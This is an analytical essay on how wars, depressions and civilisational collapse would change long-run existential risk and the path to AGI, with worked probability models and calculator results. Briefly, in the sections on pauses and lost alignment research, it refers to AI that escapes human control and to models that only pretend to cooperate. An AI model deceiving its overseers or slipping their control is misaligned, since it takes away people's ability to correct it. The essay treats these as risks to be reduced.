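The length of the delay depends on which parts of AI development a catastrophe damages. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate the effect of losing chips. It models the last stretch of AI development, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the paper's example, this stretch takes 18 months at full speed, a figure from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed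 of research.

Gan does not consider a war, but the same equations give a rough idea of what one would do. If the supply of new chips stopped at the start of this stretch, labs that kept all their existing chips would take about 32 months to get through it instead of 18. Labs that lost three quarters of their computing power would take just over five years, and labs that lost 99% would take about 26 years.

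Once AI can automate its own development, losing the chip factories might delay progress by little more than a year. The delay would be much longer if AGI were further away. If the equations held over a longer period, progress that takes five years with growing computing power would take about 45 years if computing power stayed fixed. A war over Taiwan would slow progress this way only until other countries replaced its factories, because computing power could then start growing again.

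Those figures hold only if the labs still have electricity, staff and money. A damaged power grid could idle chips that survived. Skilled people are harder to replace, because much of what they know has never been written down, but after most regional wars researchers in several countries could carry on the work. Data and trained models are the easiest to save, since a copy in one surviving data centre could be enough. Funding may be the most vulnerable, because leading companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and rebuilding cities and feeding refugees would compete for that money. Governments might still pay for military AI, as they did for the Manhattan Project during the Second World War.

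A severe regional war could therefore delay AGI by a year to several decades. A delay of centuries would require industry to collapse nearly everywhere, and survivors would face different dangers during the delay.

### Which dangers would remain

One of Beckstead's main worries is a "risky stall", in which science stops advancing after a catastrophe and something else wipes out humanity before scientific progress resumes. People don't need new science to use or copy existing weapons. A country that could no longer train a frontier AI model might still keep its warheads, and a terrorist group might still learn to make a pathogen that others had designed years before. The danger would be greater if the next generation of biological weapons had been invented before the first catastrophe.

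A stall also gives slower problems time to grow. Beckstead suggests that people might use up fossil fuels before finding a substitute, or suffer centuries of climate change without the technology to deal with it. An authoritarian regime might take power while other countries were weak and later use advanced technology to make its rule permanent.

AI that falls short of AGI could add to the danger. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, because specialised systems could set off a major war or spread the ability to make bioweapons. A setback at that point might leave people with AI that helps attackers but without the more capable AI that was supposed to help defenders.

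After a much deeper collapse, the survivors might have no working weapons of mass destruction. Their wait would be close to a pause, with natural disasters as the main threat. If the annual risk of natural extinction is one in 870,000, a thousand years of waiting adds about a 0.1% risk of extinction, roughly as much as one year at the rate in the table. But the human-made dangers would return with industry, and people would have to live through them a second time.

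A setback prolongs the dangerous period most, relative to the damage it does, when it is large enough to stop progress but leaves the weapons in place. Even a severe economic depression could do this. One researcher who models repeated collapse imagines a depression that sets the world back ten years while the risk of a civilisation-wrecking catastrophe is 0.2% a year. The extra decade adds roughly a 2% chance of such a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cut humanity's chance of long-term success by 20%, the depression lowers the expected value of the long-term future by 2% × 20%, or 0.4%.

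The researcher offered these numbers only as a rough guide, and the 20% may be too high. Replacing it with the 3.4% estimated earlier for L lowers the expected loss from 0.4% to about 0.07%. But depressions are much more common than nuclear wars. If each one causes a 0.4% loss, a one-in-ten chance of such a depression is as bad in expectation as a 0.04% chance of extinction, which is about half the extinction risk the superforecasters assigned to nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens combined.

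### When slower progress raises the total risk

In the simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, the annual risk depends only on the level of technology, and humanity passes through every level in turn. To find the total risk, multiply the annual risk at each level by the years spent there and add up the results. In symbols, with A for the level of technology, δ(A) for the annual risk at that level and Ȧ for the speed of progress, the total is

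X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X).

If progress is half as fast, humanity spends twice as long at each level and X doubles, so a 65% chance of survival would drop to 42%. If technology stops at any level with some risk, X grows without limit and catastrophe is certain in the end. Slower progress makes no difference to the final outcome only if risk never falls far enough for humanity to survive, in which case it changes only the date of the catastrophe. An early version of the work, written by Aschenbrenner alone, concluded that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future.

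This argument depends on more advanced technology eventually being safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because richer people will pay more for safety, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. Thorstad objected that the early version tied risk to consumption. In the 2024 version, risk rises with technology unless policy holds it down, and they think this answers his objection. Long-term survival is then possible if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

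The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The annual risk climbs to 0.1% today, keeps rising for about another 25 years and then falls. In the simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from today onward. If technology suddenly advanced by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years.

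By the same calculation, a setback to the technology of ten years ago would lower the chance by about 0.6 percentage points. A setback to 1949 would lower it by about 2.5 points, or 4% of the original chance, because humanity would have to get through the Cold War and the decades after it again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a return to 1924 and point out that enough repeats of the past century would presumably make a catastrophe inevitable, although a single repeat is much less serious.

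These figures lower the earlier estimate of r. In the illustration that gave 96.6%, industry kept running somewhere in 80% of setbacks. If each of those setbacks adds 20 years of state risk at 0.1% a year, and each worldwide collapse adds a 4% risk from reliving the industrial age, r falls to about 94%. L then rises from 3.4% to 5.7%, provided the later society is otherwise as good as the present one. Most of the increase comes from the milder setbacks because they are more common.

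The model may understate the harm because it uses a single variable for both wealth and dangerous technology, so a setback reduces both together. A real war could leave countries much poorer but with many of their warheads intact. They would then have less to spend on safety while still facing the risks of an advanced society.

Wealth might also do less for safety than the model assumes. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early version, one participant objected that fear of conquest can make countries spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. If so, avoiding a setback would still spare humanity some dangerous years, but getting richer might not end the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if governments handle risk badly enough for long enough, slower technological progress could be safer.

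Their results for transition risk are also less one-sided. If inventing a technology carries the same risk however quickly it happens, speed doesn't change the total risk. If making several inventions at once is disproportionately dangerous, a slower pace reduces the total. But a setback before AGI might not slow the later transition to AGI, because the later society could start decades late and then develop it just as fast.

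Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that, once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The result concerns technology as a whole, so it does not rule out slowing one especially dangerous technology while the rest advances.

### A forced delay and a chosen pause

The strongest argument for a delay is that people could use the time to prepare. Beckstead was unconvinced, partly because he expected much of the preparation to get easier as the technology came closer.

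One of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own examples shows when the argument would work. In it, safety measures improve steadily over time, whatever happens to technology. Faster technological progress can then outpace them and turn a decent chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Delaying that progress would be valuable in such a world, provided that whatever caused the delay did not also stop the safety measures from improving.

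A chosen pause is much more likely to meet that condition. Suppose that AI risk starts at 10% and other existential risk is 0.1% a year. If safety research continues through a 20-year pause and cuts the remaining AI risk by 10% each year, AI risk falls to 1.2% and humanity's chance of success rises from 90% to 96.8%. If a war causes the same delay and safety research stops, the chance falls to 88.2%. To keep the chance at 90%, research would have to cut the remaining AI risk by an average of about 1% a year. A functioning research field could easily do that, but researchers in a country without reliable electricity might struggle to.

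In Gan's model, slowing down adds months of state risk, and it reduces the transition risk only if safety research makes each later step less dangerous. In Gan's main example, labs begin a pause by using all their computing power for safety research. At the central estimate of its productivity, this halves the danger every 2.9 months, so a year of it would halve the danger about four times. Because computing power keeps growing, a lab that starts a year late can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research or for customers.

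One such plan would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 75% at full speed to 8%, even if safety research were only just productive enough to meet the plan's targets for risk and delay. The size of the improvement is very uncertain, because the 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But a war that destroyed data centres or turned them over to the military would take away the computing power the plan depends on.

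A deliberate pause can also be better timed than one caused by a catastrophe. Bostrom expects safety research to make moderate progress before AGI exists, then much faster progress for weeks or months once researchers can test the real system. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year before it slows. He therefore often favours moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before putting it to use. His calculations count only the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die during a long wait, so someone concerned with the long-term future could accept a longer pause. His point about when research is most productive still applies, and it supports Beckstead's answer because a catastrophe before AGI would add years at the stage when safety research is least productive.

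Deliberate pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that work might continue in secret or move to the military, that enforcing a ban might require a dangerously powerful state, and that the world would stay exposed to other threats for longer. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could cause a sudden, especially risky jump in AI capabilities. A war that destroyed the chip factories would make that jump less likely, but it would probably encourage secrecy and military control.

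## Would the later society handle AGI better or worse?

A war that shut down safety research might also kill the researchers and bring different governments to power. The society that later built AGI could then face a higher or lower risk from it, b. If that society succeeded, its future could be worth more or less than V, which would change k. The estimate that a setback is about 6% as bad as extinction assumes that b equals the present risk from AI, a, and that k is 1. If a is 10% and r is 94%, L doubles if b rises to just under 16% or k falls to about 0.94.

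### How much alignment research would survive

Survivors might lose most of the research on aligning AI, and MacAskill expects them to unless people deliberately preserve it. Nearly all of it exists as digital files. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away without power, so a consumer drive may start losing data after a few years. Hard drives keep data longer, but after decades of disuse many need specialist work before they will spin. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's computer code, has put copies in an Arctic vault on film meant to last 500 to 1,000 years, but survivors might not have the equipment to read the film.

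Even undamaged files might be unusable. To run an old AI model, people would need working chips and the right drivers, operating systems and compilers. Capacitors dry out and solder joints crack, so by the time anyone could power a data centre again, its machines would probably no longer work. Researchers also haven't written down much of what they know, such as which training methods work in practice and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. Far fewer people have this knowledge than know how to farm. If there were 1,000 experienced alignment researchers and a catastrophe killed 99% of people at random, about ten would survive, and they would probably be scattered and occupied with finding food.

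Several of MacAskill's readers were more optimistic. One pointed out that files can outlast the devices that hold them because people copy them. A few gigabytes of papers cost almost nothing to copy, so they would disappear only if people couldn't make new drives and computers before the old ones failed. Another reader thought the most important insights about AI could fit into a small book, though later researchers would need to do a lot of work to apply them. Others expected people to try very hard to recover the old knowledge, because historians would be fascinated by a more advanced civilisation and investors could get rich by learning which of its technologies had worked.

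Those investors would probably look for ways to build powerful AI before looking for ways to make it safe. If they succeeded, AI might develop faster the second time. So b depends less on the total amount of safety knowledge lost than on the amount lost relative to knowledge of how to build AI. If people lost both, they would have to relearn both, and safety research could keep pace. It would be worse if they still knew how to build powerful AI but had lost the research on controlling it.

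The reader who raised this comparison then wondered whether keeping the recipes might help, because safety researchers can do more useful work when they have capable models to study. Keeping them would be most likely to help if computing power were scarce, because researchers could then build and study fairly capable models years before anyone had enough chips to build AGI.

The later society might also rediscover alignment methods while learning to build capable AI. For example, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, makes models more capable and teaches them to behave as their developers want. A society that never reinvented it might never reach AGI. This argument is weaker for methods that a profitable product doesn't need, such as ways to detect a model that only pretends to cooperate.

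MacAskill's argument is about catastrophes after AGI, when people would have an alignment method that had already worked and perhaps aligned systems to advise them. Before AGI there is much less to lose, because nobody knows whether today's methods will work on AI far more capable than people. Suppose all the alignment research so far has cut AI risk from 12% to 10%. If survivors lost all of it and never rediscovered any, b would be 12% and L would rise from 6% to about 8%. Most setbacks would probably do less damage, because some countries would keep their industry, files and some of their researchers.

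Part of the risk may also be the same for every society. Suppose there is a 5% chance that alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time, and that if it is solvable, the present society has about a 5% chance of failing through its own mistakes. The total risk is then about 10%. A later society twice as likely to fail this way would face a total risk of about 15% rather than 20%, because only the second part of the risk would double.

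### War and the race to build AGI

Beckstead is more worried about who will be in charge than about lost research. He fears "irrevocable technological mistakes", and his examples include misaligned superintelligence, genetic enhancement and climate geoengineering. He wants people to make choices about such technologies in the best possible circumstances, and he thinks today's are quite favourable by historical standards. A catastrophe could weaken open societies, leave an authoritarian regime with as much influence as the United States has now, or make wars between countries more common. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, and a similar programme with more advanced technology could be far more destructive.

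Brian Tomasik, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, expects war to affect AGI much as it affected nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India developed its bomb after conflict with China, Pakistan after its 1971 war with India, and Israel amid conflict with its neighbours. War makes governments spend heavily on new technology, take more risks to get it first, and become less willing to cooperate. Tomasik fears that countries in this position would build whatever AGI they could get to work, when they might otherwise have built it cautiously and together.

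The most severe catastrophes might have the opposite effect. If only one country kept its industry, it could take its time with AGI because it would have no rival, so b might fall. Tomasik also mentions a minority view that more authoritarian governments could handle the future better because they can coordinate people and enforce safeguards. But nobody could stop the one industrial country from imposing its values on everyone else, so k might fall as well.

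### Would survivors treat the disaster as a warning?

A disaster might make survivors more careful with dangerous technology, but Beckstead doubts that they would apply the lesson broadly enough. People still mention the 1918 influenza when they argue for better defences against pandemics, but that pandemic did much less to prepare the world for nuclear weapons. Similarly, a pandemic that killed a billion people might lead to much better biosecurity without making anyone more careful about AI.

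Covid-19 gives some reason to doubt that disasters prepare people even for another of the same kind. In a footnote to *How to make the future better*, MacAskill says the world is not much better prepared for a new pandemic than it was before Covid-19. In some ways it is worse prepared, because pandemics have become more political and people seem to trust vaccines less. He doesn't think the 1918 influenza helped the world prepare for Covid-19 either. One reader disagreed, arguing that the response would have been worse without earlier pandemics and pointing to the rapid development of vaccines.

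Both could be partly right, since past epidemics may have taught scientists a lot without making governments or the public more willing to prepare. For AGI, that willingness probably matters more, because a company or country that thinks it can win has to be persuaded to slow down.

A war over AI would be a much more direct warning. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, the forum writer OscarD (2026) imagines a country that falls behind in the race to superintelligence and starts a war out of fear. The war turns nuclear, and fewer than a billion people survive the nuclear winter that follows. Survivors might decide that nobody should ever race again, or that the mistake was falling behind. OscarD expects the warning to have only a small effect, which could even be harmful if it made countries more suspicious of one another.

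The world wars produced both reactions. Countries founded the United Nations after World War II to prevent another world war, but World War II would not have happened without World War I. Tomasik thinks wars usually lead to more wars.

How long AGI is delayed also matters. After a 20-year delay, many of the people in charge would remember the catastrophe, but they would also remember who had attacked them. After 500 years, both the lesson and the hatred might have faded. MacAskill notes that the plagues of Justinian's time did not prepare anyone for Covid-19.

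### Is today's society better than average?

MacAskill thinks the present society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If he is right, a later society will probably do worse because of regression to the mean, just as a student who gets an exceptionally high mark on one test will usually get a lower one on the next. He illustrates this with a risk from AI of 5% now and 20% after a catastrophe. With r at 94%, a setback would then be 21% as bad as extinction.

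How far b moves towards the average depends on how much of the present society survives. Let m be the average risk from AI across all the societies that might build AGI, and let s be the share of today's difference from that average that carries over. Then

b = m + s(a − m)

Suppose a is 10% and m is 20%. After a regional war that leaves most institutions standing, s might be 0.9, which makes b 11%. After a worldwide collapse, s might be 0.2, which makes b 18%. But if a is 50% and m is 30%, the same collapse lowers the risk from 50% to 34%. People who think today's society is handling AI badly should therefore expect a later one to do better. Nobody can measure m, because no other society has come this close to AGI.

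The same reasoning applies to a later society's values, and so to k. The social progress that Beckstead regards as unprecedented includes the spread of democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery, civil rights, women's equality and historically low rates of violence. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that today's level of democracy is "fairly contingent" and higher than he would expect if history ran again. He also expects people to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and morally open-minded after a catastrophe.

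Other people have challenged this argument, and MacAskill admits that he doesn't find it very strong and might be biased towards it for obvious reasons. OscarD points out that people usually approve of the values they grew up with, and that the Romans probably thought they had made moral progress too, but he still thinks the evidence for real progress is very strong.

Other critics think modern civilisation has done more harm than good, because it damages the environment, increases inequality, treats animals badly and destroys traditional cultures. Beckstead disagrees, and adds that people could correct many of these problems in ways that do far less harm than a catastrophe would.

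In the comments on *Odds of recovering values after collapse*, a 2022 forum question, one participant imagined history with the Qing, Ottoman, Soviet or Nazi empire dominant and saw many ways moral thought could have turned out worse. Another replied that a different dominant culture might have embraced economic equality much earlier or given up meat on moral grounds. If so, a society that rebuilt after a collapse might end up with values that are quite different from today's but no worse.

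### Which societies would a catastrophe strike?

Catastrophes may also be more likely to strike liberal societies. A world government could prevent many wars, but it might also be less liberal than a world of independent countries. Suppose half of possible worlds are centralised, with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and half are decentralised, with a 6% chance. Three quarters of catastrophes would then happen in decentralised worlds. Preventing one would probably save an unusually liberal society, so k would be lower than a comparison with the average society suggests.

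Trammell's argument about averted nuclear wars points in the other direction, because worlds on the brink of nuclear war may be unusually violent. Both effects are weaker for a catastrophe that happens soon. People already know that their world has no world government and several hostile nuclear powers, so they would learn little more about it if a war broke out. MacAskill was thinking of catastrophes after AGI, and nobody yet knows what kind of society those would affect.

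### Democracy after a collapse

In his chapter on recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse* (edited by Miguel Centeno and colleagues), Haydn Belfield considers extinction and permanent collapse unlikely after a global disaster, though he doesn't rule them out. He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse than those that dominate now.

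OscarD thinks democracies would probably survive a nuclear war better than other countries. The war would devastate the United States and Europe, but also China and Russia. After consulting language models, OscarD lists the least affected regions as Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are unusually democratic. Boyd and Wilson's research on islands supports including Australia and New Zealand.

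After a deeper collapse, people might have to invent democracy again. OscarD asked the AI model Claude to list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each one was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. After checking the borderline cases by hand, OscarD counted about four that developed democracy independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. If each isolated group of survivors had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming a democracy, there would be about an 81% chance that at least one of 30 groups would do so. OscarD regards this as weak evidence. Democracy would also be more likely to return if survivors remembered it, as people in Australia or New Zealand probably would for a century or more.

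One democracy among thirty states would matter most if it was the first to rebuild industry and then spread across the world. OscarD thinks it might be, because Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* that inclusive political institutions support long-run growth. But according to a summary of the book that Tomasik quotes, countries with repressive institutions can also grow while they are far behind the technological frontier. Survivors working from old books and scrap metal could likewise copy inventions instead of making new ones. Democracies might therefore have little economic advantage until the survivors had nearly regained the technology lost in the catastrophe, and by then AGI could be close.

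Democracies might also struggle if most of their neighbours were dictatorships. One forum commenter suggested that a world full of Soviet-style states could refuse to trade with the few democracies and deliberately hold them back. The commenter found this less worrying after remembering that democracies and market economies first appeared when no other countries had them.

Past disasters provide some evidence that democracies are more resilient. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a literature review on societal collapse, reports that societies with wider political participation tended to recover better from major catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. In recent decades, democracies have also generally managed crises better than other governments. But these disasters left much of the world able to help, and none required anyone to rebuild industry.

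Even if democracy eventually recovered, it might not do so before people built AGI. In a reply to OscarD, the researcher David Denkenberger warned that a temporary decline in values could influence the values of AGI, which might then make the worse values permanent. Like Beckstead, he worried about permanent totalitarian rule. If a war delayed AGI by 20 years and damaged politics for 50, people would build AGI while politics was still damaged. A collapse that delayed AGI by centuries would leave more time for democracy to recover, so in this respect a smaller setback could be worse than a larger one.

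### How much worse or better the future could be

Tomasik thinks future cooperation is one of the things that matter most. If countries built AGI together, they could take account of many people's values, including concern for suffering, whereas the leaders of a country that won a race could ignore everyone else's. He also thinks the future has more room to become much worse than much better, so he calls a catastrophe a roll of the dice that people should generally avoid.

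He also lists several ways a catastrophe might help. People who have suffered may care more about the suffering of others, and slower economic growth might leave more time to think about the risks of new technology. According to a disputed theory called the resource curse, countries rich in oil and minerals are more likely to become authoritarian, so survivors with fewer resources might be more democratic. A common threat can also bring enemies together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups at a summer camp began to cooperate when they faced problems they could solve only together.

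Tomasik gives reasons to doubt some of these benefits. Desperate people have less energy to worry about others, and faster growth can make people wiser and less hostile to one another as well as richer. He finds the idea that danger encourages cooperation extremely speculative. He also thinks advanced technology may require some humane values. If so, any society able to build AGI would have them, and the loss from a catastrophe would be smaller. But he can imagine a technologically advanced dictatorship, and present-day China shows that a country can develop advanced technology without democracy.

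Carl Shulman, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks effects like these, including a loss of liberal values, could contribute at least as much as extinction to the long-run harm of a nuclear war. MacAskill likewise suspects that, under many plausible assumptions, a setback would affect the quality of a successful future at least as much as the chance of existential catastrophe, but he is unsure whether the effect on quality would be good or bad.

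A change in values could have such a large effect because survivors would probably recover, and the change would affect every future in which they did. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% for both societies and r is 94%. The 6% chance of never reaching AGI then lowers expected value by 0.06 × 0.9V, or 0.054V. If success is worth 10% less after a setback, expected value falls by a further 0.94 × 0.9 × 0.1V, or about 0.085V. A 6.4% fall in k would lower expected value as much as the 6% chance of never reaching AGI.

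Opinions vary widely on whether values would improve or worsen. In the 2022 forum question, Aldred asked people to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of the population died and technology later recovered, and to estimate how many would end up with worse, similar or better values than before. One participant guessed 45 worse and 55 better, with very high uncertainty. In another copy of the discussion of *Odds of recovering values after collapse*, two others expected mostly worse or similar values.

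To turn these guesses into estimates of L, we have to assume how much better or worse the future would be. In the table, better values raise k to 1.1, and worse values lower it to 0.9 (a small loss) or 0.8 (a larger one). The table uses the same risk from AI before and after the setback.

| Worse / similar / better values | L if worse values mean k = 0.9 | L if worse values mean k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
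| 45 / 0 / 55 | 5% | 9% |
| 50 / 20 / 30 | 8% | 13% |
| 69 / 30 / 1 | 12% | 19% |

The most optimistic participant thought better values were more likely than worse ones. Even so, L rises from 6% to 9% if worse values do twice as much harm as better values do good. For a setback to cause no long-run loss, survivors would need to build a future that is on average at least about 6% better than the one today's society would build (k ≥ 1.06), to make up for the chance that they never reach AGI.

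## Models in which civilisation can collapse more than once

The estimates so far allow for one setback at most. But a society that rebuilt after a nuclear war would eventually regain today's technology, including nuclear weapons, and face the same dangers again, so it could collapse more than once. To estimate how much a collapse would reduce the expected value of the future, we need the probability that humanity eventually reaches existential security, however many attempts that takes.

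*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, by the forum writer Arepo (2023), represents civilisation as rising and falling through a series of states. It uses a Markov chain, which is a list of states together with the probability of moving from each one to every other. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how civilisation reached it. The original version of the model had seven states.

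| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity has died out and left no descendants |
| Survival | People are struggling to stay alive in the years or decades after an extreme catastrophe |
| Preindustrial | Technology is at a level from before the industrial revolution |
| Industrial | People have factories and engines, but no weapons that could wreck civilisation |
| Perils | People have such weapons, but no self-sustaining settlements isolated from one another |
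| Multiplanetary | At least two settlements could each carry on and expand if the others disappeared |
| Interstellar | People have settled at least two star systems, or have become existentially secure in some other way |

Extinction and the interstellar state are end points, and a civilisation in any other state keeps moving between states until it reaches one of them. The future is worth V if it ends in the interstellar state and nothing if it ends in extinction. Permanent stagnation and permanent dictatorship have no states of their own and count as routes on which humanity never leaves Earth and eventually dies out.

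### A small chain worked by hand

Four states are enough to show the method. Suppose that a civilisation in the time of perils has an 80% chance of becoming secure, a 10% chance of going extinct and a 10% chance of collapsing to a preindustrial state. From there, it has a 90% chance of returning to the time of perils and a 10% chance of dying out first. Let x be the chance of eventual security from the time of perils, and y the chance from the preindustrial state. Then

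x = 0.8 + 0.1y

y = 0.9x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.8 + 0.09x. So x = 0.8/0.91, or 87.9%, and y is 79.1%. A collapse lowers the chance of success by 8.8 percentage points, while extinction would lower it by 87.9. The long-run loss from a collapse, L, is therefore 10% of the loss from extinction.

That 10% is the chance of never recovering. Survivors who return to the time of perils have the same prospects they had before, so y is always 0.9 times x. Making collapses more common doesn't change this ratio. If the chance of collapse rises to 50% and the chance of security falls to 40%, x drops to 72.7%, but L is still 10%.

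In the cyclical model, every civilisation has the same odds as earlier ones at the same level of technology. Repeated collapse can make the whole future less promising in this model, but it can't make a single collapse worse relative to extinction. Later civilisations would have to face worse odds than the present one for a collapse to reduce the future's expected value by more than the risk of never recovering does.

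### Why later attempts might go worse

Arepo's November 2023 revision of the cyclical model drops the survival state, because Luisa Rodriguez's work suggested that people would almost certainly get through it. It also splits the time of perils into the current one and all later ones. Later civilisations would have to start again from the beginning of the nuclear age and get through their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis to reach today's technology. They would also have almost none of the fossil fuels that powered the first industrial revolution, but they would have at least one catastrophe and one earlier civilisation to learn from.

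A global shock could also move humanity straight from the current time of perils to a later one, if it destroyed much of modern technology but spared the nuclear arsenals and a good part of industry.

We can add the split to the small chain by keeping the odds for the current time of perils and the 90% chance of recovery, but giving later civilisations a 65% chance of security, a 20% chance of another collapse and a 15% chance of extinction. Their chance of eventual success is then 0.65/(1 − 0.2 × 0.9), or 79.3%. The chance from the preindustrial state is 90% of that, or 71.3%, and the chance from today is 87.1%. L rises from 10% to 18%, although survivors are just as likely to recover as before.

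The decay model numbers each civilisation so that the odds can worsen with every collapse. The rationale is that each civilisation uses the resources that are easiest to get and leaves the next with less. Forests and topsoil can return during a long preindustrial period, but phosphorus and much of the scrap metal would be harder to recover each time.

A limit on the number of attempts can make collapses harmful even if each attempt has the same odds. Suppose every civilisation has a 30% chance of reaching security, a 10% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of a collapse from which it is certain to recover. With unlimited attempts, the chance of eventual success is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, and a collapse doesn't change it. If resources last for only three attempts, the chance is 58.8% at the start, 48% after one collapse and 30% after two. The first collapse is then 18% as bad as extinction, and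 the second is 37.5% as bad. A third would be as bad as extinction because the survivors couldn't try again.

What would help survivors most depends on which limit applies. If natural disasters are the main threat during a long recovery, time is scarce, and a faster recovery helps. If resources are scarce, it may be better to leave more of them behind, even if the survivors take longer to rebuild. In that case, a nuclear war would be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people, because it would destroy resources that several later civilisations could have used.

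If the odds hardly worsen from one civilisation to the next, small but permanent damage could matter more. Suppose each civilisation has a 0.5% chance of reaching security, a 0.5% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of collapse followed by recovery. Humanity would go through about a hundred civilisations on average and have a 50% chance of eventually reaching security. If some lasting harm, such as a build-up of toxic metals, cut each civilisation's chance of security to 0.3% and raised its chance of collapse and recovery to 99.2%, the chance of eventually reaching security would fall to 37.5%. But few people expect humanity to need anywhere near a hundred attempts, and over a handful of attempts the same harm would make little difference.

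### What the calculators give

Two calculators turn these models into estimates. The simple one runs in a web browser and uses the revised states, with separate odds for current and future perils. Each entry has to be an average over all the times humanity might pass through a state, which is awkward because the number of passes depends on the entries.

The full calculator is a program with about 65 inputs. It divides every time of perils into "progress years", each representing the technology that a year of uninterrupted progress would bring, so it can include small setbacks such as a ten-year depression. The annual danger from each kind of technology starts at zero, climbs as the technology matures and then levels off. A collapse can stretch this curve, so that a civilisation with poorer resources spends longer with dangerous weapons before it can settle other planets. If the risk of collapse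 is 0.2% a year, for example, extending the time of perils from 100 to 200 years raises the total risk from 18% to 33%.

The results also depend on how common large setbacks are compared with small ones, which is hard to capture in a simple formula. If the chance of a setback falls exponentially with its size, setbacks of more than a few years almost never happen. If it falls linearly, the past century should have contained many setbacks of several years, but nearly all falls in world GDP have set it back by two years or less. The calculator offers both versions and their average.

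The table gives the results for a fall to preindustrial or early industrial technology. The simple calculator averages over all later civilisations, while the full calculator covers only the first civilisation after a collapse.

| Inputs | Chance of success today | After a fall to preindustrial technology | L for that fall | After a fall to industrial technology | L for that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
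| Simple calculator | 52% | 23% | 0.56 | 27% | 0.48 |
| Full calculator, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 0.44 | 25% | 0.35 |
| Full calculator, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 0.17 | 69% | 0.02 |
| Full calculator, Denkenberger's inputs | 62% | 45% | 0.27 | 57% | 0.09 |

David Denkenberger supplied his own inputs when he reviewed the work. He co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after a global catastrophe. The author chose the other inputs. The pessimistic set describes a fragile world in which falling energy returns leave civilisation exposed to a single large shock. The optimistic set assumes that rebuilding would be fairly easy, at least the first time. The author's best guess is closer to the pessimistic set.

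All these values of L, except the optimistic one for a fall to industrial technology, are well above the 6% estimated earlier, partly because they apply to much worse disasters. The 6% is an average over setbacks of all sizes, and industry keeps running somewhere in most of those.

The rest of the difference comes mainly from what happens after recovery. People in a preindustrial state can only die out or rebuild industry, so their chance of rebuilding is the chance of success from the preindustrial state divided by the chance from the industrial state. This is about 88% with the pessimistic inputs, 86% with the optimistic ones and 79% with Denkenberger's. The pessimistic and optimistic inputs differ much more in a rebuilt industrial society's chance of getting through its time of perils. With the optimistic inputs, that chance is almost as high as the present society's, and with the pessimistic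 ones it is only about two-thirds as high.

The same is true of the 0.56 from the simple calculator. It gives a 28% chance of success from a future time of perils, so survivors in a preindustrial state have roughly an 82% chance of reaching one. If later civilisations did as well as the present one from that point, L would be about 0.18. The other 0.38 comes from assuming that their odds would be much worse.

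Nobody has good evidence for those odds. The author describes the inputs as guesses, although many of them started from published estimates. The inputs for the simple calculator are loosely based on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus as they stood in March 2024. One gave a 36% chance that the world's population falls by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, compared with 9% to 20% in the 2022 tournament. Another gave a 69% chance that, if the population fell below 400 million this century, it would pass a billion again by 3000. That forecast doesn't count slower recoveries, such as one that took until 4000.

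The models also leave out changes in values (so k is always 1) and have no separate state for AGI. The second omission matters more here, because the main route out of danger in the calculators is to settle other planets. The author saw nuclear arsenals as a continuing danger that could cause civilisation to collapse several times in much the same way, but thought AGI would probably lead quickly to extinction, to existential security, or to a world much like today's with a powerful new tool. An improved version would have separate states for civilisation before and after AGI. Until then, users could raise the extinction risk late in the current time of perils as a rough substitute.

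*Fruit picking as an existential risk*, a later piece by the models' creator, judges them too simple to compare AI with other catastrophes, and probably already too complicated for most people to use. A proper comparison would need the annual risk of AI disasters and of other disasters of each size, and the effect of reducing AI risk on everything else.

### How much repeated collapse adds before AGI

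The formula for one setback can answer part of this question, because it already treats AGI as the way out. Let d be the chance that a society rebuilding after a setback suffers another one before it reaches AGI, and assume the same d for every later attempt. Solving the chain as before gives

L = 1 − r(1−d)(1−b)k / [(1−a)(1−d·r)]

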